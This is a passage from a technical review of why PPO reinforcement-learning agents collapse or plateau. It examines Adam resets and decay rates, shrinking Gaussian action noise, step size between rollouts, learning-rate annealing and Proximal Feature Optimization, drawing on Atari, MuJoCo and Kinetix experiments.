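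A small test in *Self-Driving Car Racing* gave a less encouraging result. A PPO agent with standard Adam reached an average score of about 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. With both decay rates at 0.99, the agent reached 700 in under 100,000 steps but also collapsed very quickly. The paper suggests that the rates needed more tuning. One informal experiment on one task is weak evidence, but it illustrates that limiting each step to α doesn't make a run safe if α is too large.

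A drawback of lowering β₂ is that the shorter memory makes the denominator noisier. *Adapt or Forget* derives an upper bound on how closely Adam can follow a moving optimum, and one term in the bound is proportional to 1 − β₂. That factor is ten times larger at 0.99 than at 0.999, and a hundred times larger at 0.9. In this theory, a high β₂ suits long, stable stretches of training and a lower one suits rapid adaptation. A PPO run involves both, because the data stay fixed during a round and change between rounds.

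### Resetting Adam between rollouts

Another approach keeps the standard rates but resets part of Adam's state whenever a new rollout arrives. The more drastic version sets m, v and the step counter t to zero, because averages from an old problem can point the wrong way on a new one. This version comes from research on value-based algorithms such as DQN, which learn the value of each action instead of a separate policy.

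After a full reset, the first corrected averages are g and g², so every weight moves by almost exactly α in the direction given by a single minibatch. In ordinary training, weights with noisy gradients move much less because those gradients partly cancel in m. A full reset keeps old gradients from affecting the updates but makes the steps noisier.

Ellis and colleagues proposed a milder version, called Adam-Rel, which keeps m and v but sets t back to zero. The early-training corrections then apply again and multiply each step by

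√(1 − β₂ⁿ) / (1 − β₁ⁿ),

where n counts the steps since the reset. For a very large jump in the gradient, this factor exactly cancels the overshoot and the step is α. With no jump, the factor is 0.32 on the first step, 0.15 on the twelfth and 0.15 on the sixteenth. Over the 16 steps of an Atari rollout, a weight with a steady gradient then moves by only 2.8α instead of 16α. Resetting the counter therefore also works as a large cut in the learning rate, a benefit that Ellis and colleagues compare to annealing.

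They tested the methods with PPO on 55 Atari games for 40 million frames, using ten seeds (three for equal decay rates), and on Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, using eight seeds. Moalla and colleagues separately tested a full reset after every rollout and equal decay rates of 0.9, on the Atari games where collapse was most severe and on Gravitar. They applied each change to both the actor and the critic.

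| Change to Adam | Ellis and colleagues, Atari, 40 million frames | Ellis and colleagues, Craftax-Classic | Moalla and colleagues, Atari, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decay rates | no improvement | no significant difference | better features, but collapse still occurred |
| Reset of averages and counter | significantly worse | much worse | better features, but collapse still occurred |
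| Reset of counter only | better in 33 of 55 games | better on every measure | not tested |

The gains from resetting only the counter came mostly in games where PPO already did well. At the 75th percentile of scores, agents trained this way reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for ordinary Adam. On Craftax-Classic, they more often collected diamonds and ate a plant, the two hardest achievements, which agents learn late in training.

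These results do not show that a counter reset prevents collapse. Ellis and colleagues say they studied a standard number of steps and aimed to improve overall performance, whereas the 2023 paper aimed to avoid collapse. Their Atari runs were shorter than the 100 million frames in which collapse appeared on Phoenix. They did not test continuous control, which they recommend for future work.

Fully resetting Adam hurt PPO's performance, while resetting only the step counter and keeping the old averages improved scores. This is evidence against the idea that old averages harm PPO by pointing in the wrong direction, since discarding them should then have helped. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* similarly objects that a full reset may be too severe because successive rollouts may share useful information.

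Moalla and colleagues nevertheless found that a full reset and equal rates both reduced the growth of the pre-activations, raised the feature rank, brought probability ratios closer to their limits and sometimes improved scores. Both changes did poorly on Gravitar. The two studies can both be right, because noisier steps may reduce a healthy agent's skill but slow the deterioration of one that is close to collapse.

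### Collapse without oversized steps

Some Atari agents still collapsed when Adam's two decay rates were both set to 0.9, which is strong evidence that overshoot isn't necessary for collapse. With equal rates, no weight can move by more than α in one step, whatever the gradients are. The weights could have moved too far over many steps, or α could have been too large for the data, but a mismatch between Adam's averages can't have caused these collapses.

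The experiment gives less evidence about whether equal rates delay collapse, because its box plots pool all epoch counts at the end of training and would not show a delay of tens of millions of frames in the four-epoch runs. Comparing collapse times on Phoenix at four epochs, in runs extended well past 200 million frames, would test this directly.

Experiments outside reinforcement learning also suggest that Adam speeds up a loss of plasticity that can happen without Adam. Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and repeatedly shuffled the pixels to create new tasks. With plain gradient descent, which has no running averages, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. With standard Adam, the loss of plasticity was catastrophic. The share of dead units rose early to about 60%, and the effective rank dropped sharply. Adam was also usually worse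 than plain gradient descent on a smaller regression problem.

Adam may speed up this process even without large jumps. It divides by the size of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink with the gradient as those of plain gradient descent do. An agent that has almost mastered its task can therefore keep changing its weights at nearly the same rate, which would fit the steady weight growth under tuned Adam. As evidence for the mismatch specifically, Ellis and colleagues note that lowering β₂ stopped the share of dead units from increasing in value-based agents studied by Lyle and colleagues (2023). The ant's weights grew with either setting, so the two forms of damage may have partly separate causes.

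*AdamO* (2026) finds that in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, Adam's dynamics can trigger or suppress runaway growth in the critic's errors. This supports the general idea that an optimiser can cause instability, but PPO's feedback loop is different because its critic's targets stay fixed during each round and it collects new data afterwards.

Short benchmarks can't show whether an optimiser prevents collapse either. *ANO* (2025) introduces an optimiser that reached Adam's final performance on MuJoCo tasks in about 70% of the training steps, but the runs ended at one million steps, well before the point where the ant began to fail. An agent that learns faster may collapse sooner, as the car-racing agent with equal rates did.

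## Shrinking action noise in continuous control

On MuJoCo, a step size that is safe early in training can become too large later, even if Adam's updates never exceed their intended size. The actor draws each torque from a Gaussian, and as that Gaussian narrows, the same small shift in its mean changes the policy more. Grieco and colleagues propose that this narrowing is one of the main causes of lost plasticity in PPO agents with continuous actions.

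### Why sigma falls

For each joint, the agent's action is a = μ(s) + σξ, where μ(s) is the mean from the actor network and ξ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The derivative of the action's log probability density with respect to σ is (ξ² − 1)/σ, so making an action within one σ of the mean more likely narrows the Gaussian, and making a more distant action more likely widens it. Once the mean is close to the best action, nearby actions do better than average and distant ones do worse, and the updates from both reduce σ.

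Noise also lowers reward directly. On the ant task, the agent is penalized at every step by half the sum of its squared torques. Noise on eight joints adds 0.5 × 8 × σ² to this penalty on average, if nothing limits the torques. That is 4 points per step at σ = 1, four times the bonus for staying upright, and 0.04 at σ = 0.1. An agent can therefore raise its score by reducing σ without improving its mean action, and the standard MuJoCo settings have no entropy bonus to counteract this.

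*PPO-CMA* (2018) reports that σ can shrink prematurely over repeated PPO updates. It also notes that the most impressive results in the 2017 PPO paper, on the simulated Roboschool robots, came from runs that lowered the variance on a hand-tuned linear schedule instead of learning it.

### The same shift at different sigmas

If two Gaussians have the same σ and their means are Δ apart, the KL divergence between them is

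KL = Δ² / (2σ²).

A shift of 0.1 in the mean gives a KL divergence of 0.005 at σ = 1 and 0.5 at σ = 0.1. The last two columns show the probability ratio for an action one σ from the old mean, either on the side the mean moved towards or on the other side.

| σ | KL, one joint | KL, eight joints | Ratio, near side | Ratio, far side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
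| 0.2 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.65 | 0.22 |

At σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 on one joint uses up the whole clipping range of 0.2. At σ = 0.1, the same shift goes far beyond that range.

The gradient and curvature of the objective also grow as σ shrinks. The derivative of the log density with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ² = ξ/σ, and ξ is typically about 1 in size, so the gradient grows like 1/σ. The second derivative of the probability ratio r with respect to the mean is r(ξ² − 1)/σ², so the curvature grows like 1/σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and curvature about 100 times larger.

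Adam largely cancels the growth in the gradient, so each weight still moves by about the learning rate per step and the mean moves about as far as before. But the same movement now changes the policy much more, so the curvature is the greater danger for PPO with Adam.

Grieco and colleagues suggest that growing gradients also explain why setting Adam's two decay rates equal helps. A gradual fall in σ can't explain much of that benefit, though a sudden drop could explain more. If σ fell tenfold over 100,000 gradient steps, the gradient would grow by only about 2% per 1,000 steps, and Adam's steps would barely exceed the learning rate.

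### Collapse in a one-step game

Two earlier papers showed that PPO can fail in this way on very small problems. In *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, Zhang, Li and Li (2019) gave the agent a random number as its state and a reward of −a² for choosing the action a, so the best action is always 0. Over 100 runs, PPO oscillated and diverged. An entropy bonus stabilised training but led to a worse final score. Setting a minimum variance improved the reward, but training was still unstable. A smaller clipping range could delay the instability but did not prevent it.

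Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, used a game whose reward has one peak, near a = −0.9, and is only random noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy moved quickly to the peak and its σ fell. After about ten iterations, the policy drifted away from the peak and the reward dropped.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the failure to a small σ, which lets a single sampled action far from the mean cause a very large update. Clipping does not limit the size of an individual update. If the update moves the policy off the peak, the small σ then makes the agent extremely unlikely to sample the peak again. The agent in this game thus learns, collapses and fails to recover even though the environment never changes. Using either a KL penalty or a Beta distribution, which confines actions to a fixed interval, prevented the collapse.

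Hsu and colleagues also explain why this failure had gone unnoticed on the MuJoCo benchmarks. The tasks limit the range of actions, the reward usually changes smoothly with the action, and many PPO implementations use the same σ in every state, which keeps σ from shrinking quickly. Short runs may be another reason.

### Bounds for a full network

Grieco and colleagues derived bounds for the clipped objective with a neural network as the actor. They assumed that σ is the same for every joint and in every state. J(s) is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the network's weights, and σ_old is the action noise of the policy that collected the data. Their first theorem bounds the average length of the gradient g on a minibatch of N independent samples:

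E‖g‖ ≥ [√κ / (4K√(2N))] × (σ_old / σ²) × √(E‖J(s)‖²).

If σ is close to σ_old, the bound grows like 1/σ. The mean fourth power of the gradients' length must be at most K times the square of their mean squared length, which limits how extreme the gradients can be. κ is the mean squared gradient of the clipped objective divided by that of the log density.

Grieco and colleagues call these assumptions weak because they require only that certain averages exist. But the gradient is sure to grow without limit only if κ does not shrink too fast as σ falls, and κ depends on the size of the advantages. In the game of Zhang and colleagues, when the mean is at 0, the advantage of an action is σ²(1 − ξ²), which shrinks so quickly as σ falls that the raw gradient would shrink too. The standard PPO code rescales the advantages, which cancels this effect and lets the gradient grow. On a simulated robot-arm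 task, Grieco and colleagues estimated κ and K during training and found that neither fell to zero nor diverged.

The second theorem concerns the sharpness λ, the largest curvature of the objective for one sample in any direction:

E[λ²] ≥ χ × (σ_old⁴ / σ⁸) × E[ρ(s)²] − C / σ²,

where ρ(s) is the largest eigenvalue of J(s)J(s)ᵀ. With σ close to σ_old, the first term grows like 1/σ⁴, so λ grows like 1/σ². The constant χ must be positive, meaning that clipping and small advantages don't wipe out the main curvature term, and C must bound the remaining term. Grieco and colleagues knew of no efficient way to estimate χ and C, so they did not check these two assumptions. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when its learning rate exceeds 2/λ. A fall in σ from 1 to 0.1 would therefore make the largest stable learning rate about 100 times smaller.

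According to a third theorem, as σ approaches zero, the curvature grows like 1/σ² in at most n × N directions, where n is the number of joints and N is the minibatch size. With eight joints and a minibatch of 64, that is at most 512 directions for an ant actor with about 96,500 weights. The objective becomes sharply curved in these few directions and comparatively flat in the rest, so no single learning rate suits all of them. This loss of rank in the curvature is different from a loss of feature rank.

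To test the first two predictions, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm for 5,000 iterations with 30 seeds and reset σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Each reset changed σ abruptly while the weights stayed nearly the same, so the changes in gradient and sharpness that followed were mostly due to σ. Between resets, the gradient scaled as σ^−1.24 and the sharpness as σ^−2.20, consistent with the bounds. But the fitted sharpness at σ = 1 also rose about ninefold, from 2.8 in the first cycle to 25.4 in the tenth, so something other than σ was also making the objective sharper.

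### The ant on a changing floor

The best evidence that σ affects collapse comes from the ant task with changing friction, where the coefficient ranges from 0.02 to 2.00. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reported the original 100 runs, in which standard PPO learned well at the first friction level and then did worse and worse. Agents with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, largely kept their ability to adapt to each new friction level, with or without continual backpropagation. The paper attributed standard PPO's failure to a loss of plasticity in the network.

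Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the public code and 100 seeds, and recorded σ averaged over the eight joints. Standard PPO collapsed after about 4 million steps, and its σ collapsed too. σ fell less with the two methods that did not collapse, L2 regularisation alone and L2 regularisation combined with continual backpropagation. The L2 penalty may act on σ directly, because PPO code usually stores the logarithm of σ as a trainable weight. A penalty that includes this weight pulls it towards zero, and so pulls σ towards 1.

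A falling σ could still be a by-product of a failing agent, so Grieco and colleagues also controlled σ directly. In one experiment, they lowered σ along the same path as in the failing runs but multiplied the learning rate by σ². The agent did not collapse, which suggests that a small σ is dangerous mainly when the updates are too large for it. However, its reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

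The stall has at least two possible causes. With a small σ, the agent tries almost the same action every time and may never discover a gait that suits the new floor. The learning rate may also have been too low. With Adam, the shift in the mean is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a rate proportional to σ would keep the KL divergence per step about constant. A rate proportional to σ² makes the divergence per step 100 times smaller at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. Grieco and colleagues did not test a rate proportional to σ.

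The other experiment ran standard PPO with the σ schedule of the L2-regularised agents. PPO then roughly matched their rewards with no weight penalty and with Adam's standard decay rates. On this task, keeping σ high was enough to prevent the collapse.

Grieco and colleagues tested one task and one matched schedule, which is too little to support their conclusion that σ alone can fully explain why the existing remedies work. They did not run the reverse test, which would force the L2-regularised agents to follow the σ of the failing runs. If those agents kept learning, the L2 penalty would also be protecting them in some other way.

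### Scores with and without noise

Action noise lowers training scores, so they can misrank methods that end with different σ. Through the torque penalty alone, a σ of 0.3 lowers the ant's score by about 360 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, and a σ of 0.5 lowers it by about 1,000. Two agents with equally good mean actions can therefore have very different scores.

Grieco and colleagues removed this effect by making the final agents always take their mean action. The L2-regularised agents then performed as well as the standard PPO agents with matched σ. Agents with continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower, although the 2024 study had ranked that method above L2 regularisation alone. The two implementations may differ. The 2026 settings protect a newly reset unit for 1,000 updates instead of the original 10,000, though the original study found that this setting mattered little.

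A further experiment suggests that an agent can seem to have lost plasticity when it only lacks varied experience. Grieco and colleagues trained the robot arm, locked its base joint and continued training. Agents whose σ was reset to 1 solved the changed task within 100 iterations and far outperformed agents with only an entropy bonus or no bonus. The reset left the network weights unchanged, so the networks were still able to learn. On a real arm with 50 target positions, the policy trained after a reset averaged 0.045 on their accuracy score, compared with about −0.01 for the others. They deployed only one seed per method on the real arm, and the experiment tested adaptation to a new task, not collapse on an unchanging one.

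### Which collapses sigma could explain

| Collapse | Action noise in the policy | Could shrinking σ explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, changing friction | one σ per joint, the same in every state | yes, and a higher σ prevented it |
| Ant with constant friction, Hopper and Walker (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*) | same design | plausible, but untested |
| MuJoCo runs of Moalla and colleagues | σ depends on the state | some of them, perhaps |
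| Atari | no σ | no |

On Atari, the log probabilities can't cause the same explosion, because the derivative of an action's log probability with respect to any logit is at most 1 in absolute value. The collapsed Atari agents also had nearly uniform policies, unlike a Gaussian policy with a tiny σ, which is nearly deterministic.

The re-analysis covered only the ant with changing friction. The ant with constant friction is the most important untested case, because its environment doesn't change. L2 regularisation reduced the drop in performance there too, so the same mechanism may be at work. On Walker, performance fell somewhat even with L2 regularisation, so either the penalty failed to keep σ high or the decline had another cause.

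In Moalla and colleagues' MuJoCo runs, the policy's variance across states sometimes exploded instead of vanishing, so a uniformly shrinking σ is unlikely to explain every collapse. If σ grows, gradients and curvature shrink, which is the opposite of what the theorems describe.

The extreme probability ratios in these runs still suggest that σ shrank in at least some states. If σ stays fixed, shifting the mean can raise the density of an action that was ξ standard deviations away by a factor of at most exp(ξ²/2). This limit is 1.6 at one standard deviation, 7.4 at two, and about 55 over eight joints with typical draws. Shifting the mean alone could therefore hardly produce the ratios that went towards infinity before the collapse, but a sharp drop in σ during one round of updates would. Recording σ in each state during these runs would show whether it shrank.

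## Step size between rollouts, plateaus and annealing

When sigma shrinks, the same change in the weights moves the policy further. PPO can also move the policy too far between rollouts when sigma is steady and the network is healthy, and Beukman and colleagues argue that this causes many plateaus. They treat each cycle of collecting a rollout and learning from it as one step of a noisy optimiser. The step size is how far the policy moves in a cycle, which depends mainly on how tightly the objective ties the new policy to an older one. The noise is the difference between the update estimated from the rollout and the one that would really improve the policy, and it shrinks with larger rollouts.

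### Hovering around the optimum

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem that has nothing to do with games or robots. An optimiser adjusts a vector x of 50 numbers to minimise its squared length, so the best answer is zero. The exact gradient is 2x, but the optimiser sees it with random noise added to each component. The noise has a standard deviation of 3/√50 per component, so its overall length is typically S = 3. One step of size η gives

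x ← (1 − 2η)x − η × noise.

The first term pulls x towards zero and the second pushes it in a random direction. The two effects balance when the typical distance from zero is

D = S × √( η / (4(1 − η)) ).

The table applies this formula to the three step sizes in their example, which ran for about 300 steps.

| Step size η | Share of the distance left after one step, without noise | Distance at which x settles |
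|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80%, on the opposite side of zero | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.003 | 99.4% | 0.08 |

With step sizes of 0.9 and 0.1, x approaches zero equally fast, but with 0.9 it ends up fluctuating nine times further away. It jumps back and forth across the optimum, so the updates stay large while the result stops improving. The smallest step size would eventually bring x closest to zero, but after 300 updates x still has about 16% of the starting distance to cover.

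A smaller step or less noise would bring the hovering vector closer to the optimum. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so an optimiser with η = 0.9 would need 81 times as much data per step to settle at 0.5. If PPO behaves the same way, an agent on a plateau should still be making large updates and should start to improve again when its step shrinks.

### PPO-EWMA

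Testing this requires a way to change PPO's step size and nothing else, which is difficult because PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. The old policy's probabilities correct for the fact that it collected the data, and it also serves as the anchor from which clipping measures how far the new policy has moved. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, showed that a different policy can be the anchor. Their method, PPO-EWMA, uses an exponentially weighted moving average of the actor's weights θ, updated after every gradient step:

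θ_prox ← βθ_prox + (1 − β)θ.

If r′ = π_new / π_prox is the probability ratio relative to this anchor, the objective becomes

L = average of (π_prox / π_old) × min( r′ × Â, clip(r′, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ).

The fraction at the front corrects for the data having been collected by a different policy, and the clipped part discourages the policy from moving far from π_prox. Without clipping, π_prox cancels out and only the usual correction remains.

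The *centre of mass*, β / (1 − β), is the average age of the anchor in gradient steps. If the weights moved at a constant speed, the anchor would trail them by that speed times the centre of mass. Clipping discourages the policy from getting more than about one clipping range ahead of the anchor, so the policy can travel roughly that far per centre of mass, and an older anchor means a smaller step.

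To test whether the anchor must be the policy that collected the data, Hilton and colleagues trained PPO on out-of-date rollouts in 16 Procgen games. Ordinary PPO got worse after even a short delay, whether its old policy was the one that had collected the data or a more recent one. With a separate, recent anchor, scores barely fell until the data were about eight rollouts old, or more than 500,000 environment steps. They concluded that PPO needs a limit on how fast the policy changes, and that the policy's distance from the one that collected the data matters much less.

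### Plateaus on 512 simulated bodies

Beukman and colleagues used PPO-EWMA to train one agent to move 512 generated two-dimensional bodies to a goal, and scored it by the share of attempts that succeeded. Each rollout contained 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 environment steps and was followed by 256 gradient steps. Most runs lasted a billion environment steps, with five seeds per setting.

With a centre of mass of 8, the policy could move about 32 clipping ranges per rollout, and its score soon reached a low plateau. With 256, it could move about one range per rollout and did much better. With 4,096, it needed 16 rollouts to move one range and learned too slowly to finish within the billion steps. Agents on the plateau had large gradients and a large KL divergence between successive policies, as expected with the noisy optimiser.

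A setting alone can cause a lasting fall in score, without irreversible damage to the network. The best evidence comes from changing the setting partway through training. Beukman and colleagues took an agent that had reached a plateau with a centre of mass of 16 and continued its training with 256. It began to improve immediately and eventually matched agents trained with 256 from the start, so the network could still learn and the data still contained enough information to learn from. Switching a good agent from 256 to 16 made its score fall to the lower plateau.

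Beukman and colleagues also produced plateaus with ordinary PPO by widening the clipping range. More epochs made plateaus more likely, especially when the anchor was weak. On Atari, more epochs also made collapse happen sooner, and larger steps between rollouts may explain part of that effect.

They then tried to rescue the agents that used a centre of mass of 8 by changing Adam's learning rate. They tested five rates from 0.00001 to 0.003, each with and without annealing, but all of these agents did clearly worse than agents with a well-chosen centre of mass. For each rate they plotted only the better of the two schedules, so the curves don't show how much annealing helped.

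The learning rate can still matter elsewhere. On the Kinetix physics puzzles, the same researchers avoided an early plateau by cutting it to a fifth, but training then became too slow to be practical. Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, similarly trace PPO's instability to settings that are hard to tune one at a time because they jointly determine the size of its policy updates.

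### Plateaus that a smaller step may not fix

Large steps can also cause a plateau by ending exploration too early. In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 point and a distant goal worth 10. They tried 800 step sizes with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Above the best step size, training took much longer and often failed, because the policy became nearly deterministic before it found the distant goal. PPO had the same problem in this world.

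A smaller step would probably not help such an agent, because its rollouts contain few examples of better behaviour. The bodies task gives frequent rewards for progress, and Beukman and colleagues caution that their account may not extend to tasks with rare rewards, such as Gravitar on Atari.

### How a plateau differs from a collapse

| | Plateau from too large a step | Collapse on Atari |
|---|---|---|
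| Score | stops rising at a low level | falls to near random play |
| Change in the policy between rollouts | large | small once the collapse is complete |
| Gradients | large | close to zero where units are dead |
| Ability to learn | intact | largely lost, as capacity loss indicates |
| Effect of changing the step | learning resumes | untested, but unlikely to help |

Changing one setting ends the plateau on the bodies task. A smaller step can't revive an Atari network whose features are all zero, because its gradient stays zero at any learning rate.

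The two failures could still be linked, because an agent on a plateau keeps making large updates without improving, and these might gradually damage its network. The checkpoint test shows only that the networks were still healthy when Beukman and colleagues changed the setting. They did not test whether much longer training on the plateau would make the damage permanent.

### Scaling to a million environments

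Running more copies of the environment in parallel gives PPO more data per rollout, which reduces noise. But the policy still moves only about one clipping range per rollout, so the step gets smaller relative to the data collected. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and taking more gradient steps on the larger rollout.

They tested the idea on Kinetix, where a separate program chose half of the puzzles from those the agent solved about half the time and the rest at random. The usual setup stopped improving after about five billion steps, and then its score began to fall. The largest run used 128 GPUs and kept improving up to one trillion steps. To save time, it departed from the recommended recipe by using larger minibatches, a higher learning rate and more gradient steps.

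| | Usual setup | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel environments | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| Environment steps per rollout | 524,288 | 268 million |
| Minibatch size | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient steps per rollout | 256 | 8,192 |
| Gradient steps in all | 2.4 million after five billion environment steps | 30.5 million after one trillion |

The largest run took over twelve times as many gradient steps as the usual setup had taken when it stalled. If PPO always stalled after a fixed number of gradient steps, the largest run would have stalled too. But it had only three seeds, and Kinetix differs from the Atari and MuJoCo tasks where collapse is best documented. The program that selects puzzles also responds to the agent, so the data change for reasons other than the agent's own behaviour.

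In shorter Kinetix runs of two billion steps, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that adding environments on the smallest puzzles helped up to 2,048, but going to 4,096 added little. The two results are compatible, because a run with a fixed number of steps has fewer rollouts when each rollout is larger, so reducing noise helps less than it would in a run 500 times as long.

They also extended training to five billion steps with the usual number of environments. The ordinary agent's return fell while its weights kept growing, but an agent with capped weights and a different critic loss continued to improve. These changes to the network's training helped without any extra data, so noise between rollouts does not fully explain stagnation on Kinetix.

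### More environments on Atari

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* tested larger numbers of parallel environments on ten Atari games for 100 million steps, with five seeds per setting. Runs with more environments had higher scores, fewer dormant units and smaller weights. At the same rollout size of 1,024 steps, 128 environments with 8 steps each did better than the standard 8 environments with 128 steps each. The 128 environments probably provide more varied data, since neighbouring steps of one game look much alike.

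Raising the number of epochs from 4 to 8 lowered scores, and also doubling the number of environments fully restored them. The extra data per rollout may have made a larger step safe, but a simpler explanation is that the number of gradient steps returned to its standard value. CleanRL, the code library used in the study, splits each rollout into four minibatches by default, whatever its size. If the study kept that default, doubling the environments halved the number of gradient steps, which cancelled the doubling from the extra epochs. In that case, the result doesn't show whether scores recovered because of less noise or fewer updates.

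### What annealing does

If a run has a planned length T and starts at a learning rate of α₀, annealing sets the rate at time t to

α(t) = α₀ × (1 − t/T).

Adam typically moves a weight by up to about α per step, so the sum of the learning rates roughly measures how far the weights can travel. An annealed run can move them half as far as a constant-rate run of the same length. A quarter of that distance remains at the halfway point, and the last tenth of the run accounts for only 1%, so late updates barely change the policy. In the noisy example above, x settles closer to zero as the step size falls. An agent's score may similarly rise towards the end of a run as its policy fluctuates less. The 2017 Atari settings also annealed the clipping range, which further limits late changes to the policy.

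Annealing can hide a collapse that a longer run would reveal. On Phoenix, agents with four epochs and a constant learning rate apparently survived 100 million frames and then collapsed before 200 million. An annealed run of 200 million frames has the same total travel as a constant run of 100 million, so if collapse depended only on travel, the annealed agent would finish before collapsing and look stable. An annealed run planned for 400 million frames would have the travel of a constant run of 200 million, enough for the agent to collapse. Travel alone is a crude measure, because lower rates may also make each update less harmful, but the example shows why a good final score from an annealed run isn't evidence that PPO is stable.

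The planned length of a run also affects training long before the end. After 36 million frames, the learning rate is 10% of its starting value in a 40-million-frame run and 91% in a 400-million-frame run. Simply stretching the schedule therefore keeps the learning rate high for much longer than in the original tests.

Annealing does not help when a run has no planned end. Moalla and colleagues note that agents on their tasks can keep improving past the usual benchmark lengths without annealing, but an agent trained at a constant learning rate can also hover on a plateau.

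The best constant step also depends on the length of the run. Beukman and colleagues measured the ratio of data points to KL divergence between the old and new policies, so a rollout of 500,000 steps followed by a divergence of 5 gives a ratio of 100,000. Low ratios led to early plateaus and high ratios to slow learning, and the best ratio rose as the training budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion steps. Settings tuned on short benchmarks are therefore likely to produce steps that are too large for long runs.

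Some ways of controlling the step size do not require setting the length of training in advance. Robotics code that Beukman and colleagues reused adjusts the learning rate according to the measured KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.016. Collecting more data per rollout also works at any point in training, but requires more computation.

### Annealed and constant rates in long runs

No published study seems to have compared constant and annealed learning rates by training PPO with the same seeds on a game like Phoenix, well past the usual time of collapse. The closest evidence comes from runs that also differ in other ways.

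| Runs | Learning rate | Outcome | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Moalla and colleagues | constant | collapse in three of six games | no annealed comparison |
| Atari, Kim | annealed to zero | agents played well | KL penalty, ELU units and early stopping |
| MuJoCo, *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* | annealed | gradual decline on several tasks | no constant comparison |
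| Ant with changing friction, Grieco and colleagues | fell with σ² | no collapse, but a low plateau | the environment changed |

The MuJoCo runs are the most informative because scores fell even though the learning rate was decreasing. Annealing is therefore not enough to prevent a decline on some of these tasks, although a constant learning rate might have made the decline worse.

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* supports the same conclusion with a result on Atari. Agents with separate actor and critic networks collapsed at the default settings, and doubling the number of environments reduced the problem. CleanRL's Atari script anneals the learning rate by default, so these agents probably collapsed despite annealing. However, the study does not list the schedule among its settings, and its use of "collapse" may include agents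 that scored poorly throughout.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared a constant learning rate with a decaying one while training an eight-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. With the constant rate, the reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. A schedule that lowered the rate to 15% of its peak avoided the collapse with otherwise identical settings. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the failure to large late updates based on unreliable advantage estimates, which is close to Beukman and colleagues' account. It shows only one curve for the constant rate, and 280 steps is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in an Atari run, so it is only weak evidence that annealing would prevent PPO's collapse on Atari.

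## Remedies that bound features and weights

A smaller step size slows all of an agent's learning, whether or not its network is degrading. Most other remedies limit how far the network's features can move or how large its weights can grow, and some also replace units that no longer contribute.

### Proximal Feature Optimization

Moalla and colleagues designed Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) to extend the trust region from the action probabilities to the features. It adds a penalty to the loss:

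L_PFO = average over the rollout of ‖z_new(s) − z_old(s)‖²

Here z(s) is the vector of pre-activations in the actor's last hidden layer, and the old network is the one that collected the rollout. A second version of PFO penalises changes in all the hidden layers.

The penalty uses pre-activations because a dead ReLU unit outputs zero even as its pre-activation drifts. If a unit's pre-activation falls from −4 to −40 in one round, a penalty on changes in output is zero, while the PFO penalty is 36² = 1,296. PFO does more to slow the death of units than to revive them. If a unit is already dead when the round starts, the penalty pulls its pre-activation toward its old negative value, which keeps it dead.

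Moalla and colleagues set the PFO coefficient without tuning it. They tracked the size of the clipped objective in runs without PFO and chose the power of ten that brought the penalty closest to it. On Atari, this gave 1 for the last-layer version and 10 for the version covering all layers. On MuJoCo, it gave 1 with tanh and 10 with ReLU.

PFO allows only small changes in the pre-activations per round. By a rough calculation, with ε = 0.1, the clipped objective can rise by about 0.08 per round. At a coefficient of 1, the penalty cancels that gain once the 512 pre-activations have moved a distance of √0.08 ≈ 0.28, or about 0.0125 per unit. But the penalty is measured from the old network, which changes with every rollout, so PFO limits the speed of the drift but not its total size. A 100-million-frame run has 32,552 rollouts, and moving 0.28 in the same direction each time would add about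 9,000 to the norm.

PFO also does not constrain the final layer. In the toy case with two states and one shared feature, the features are frozen, so the penalty would be zero and the ratio in y would overshoot as before. If PFO makes clipping work better, it must be by keeping the features varied beforehand. DR3, a penalty from offline reinforcement learning, is closer to the toy problem because it shrinks the dot product between the features of successive states. Moalla and colleagues did not test DR3, arguing that the effect it counteracts doesn't arise when an agent learns from its own fresh data.

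### PFO on Phoenix and NameThisGame

The comparison covers the last 5% of training, which includes at least 40 Atari episodes. Agents trained with PFO had lower pre-activation norms, fewer dead units, less capacity loss and higher feature rank. Their ratio violations were also smaller, as measured by the excess ratio. This is the average ratio above 1 + ε divided by the average ratio below 1 − ε, so at ε = 0.1 it is never less than 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22.

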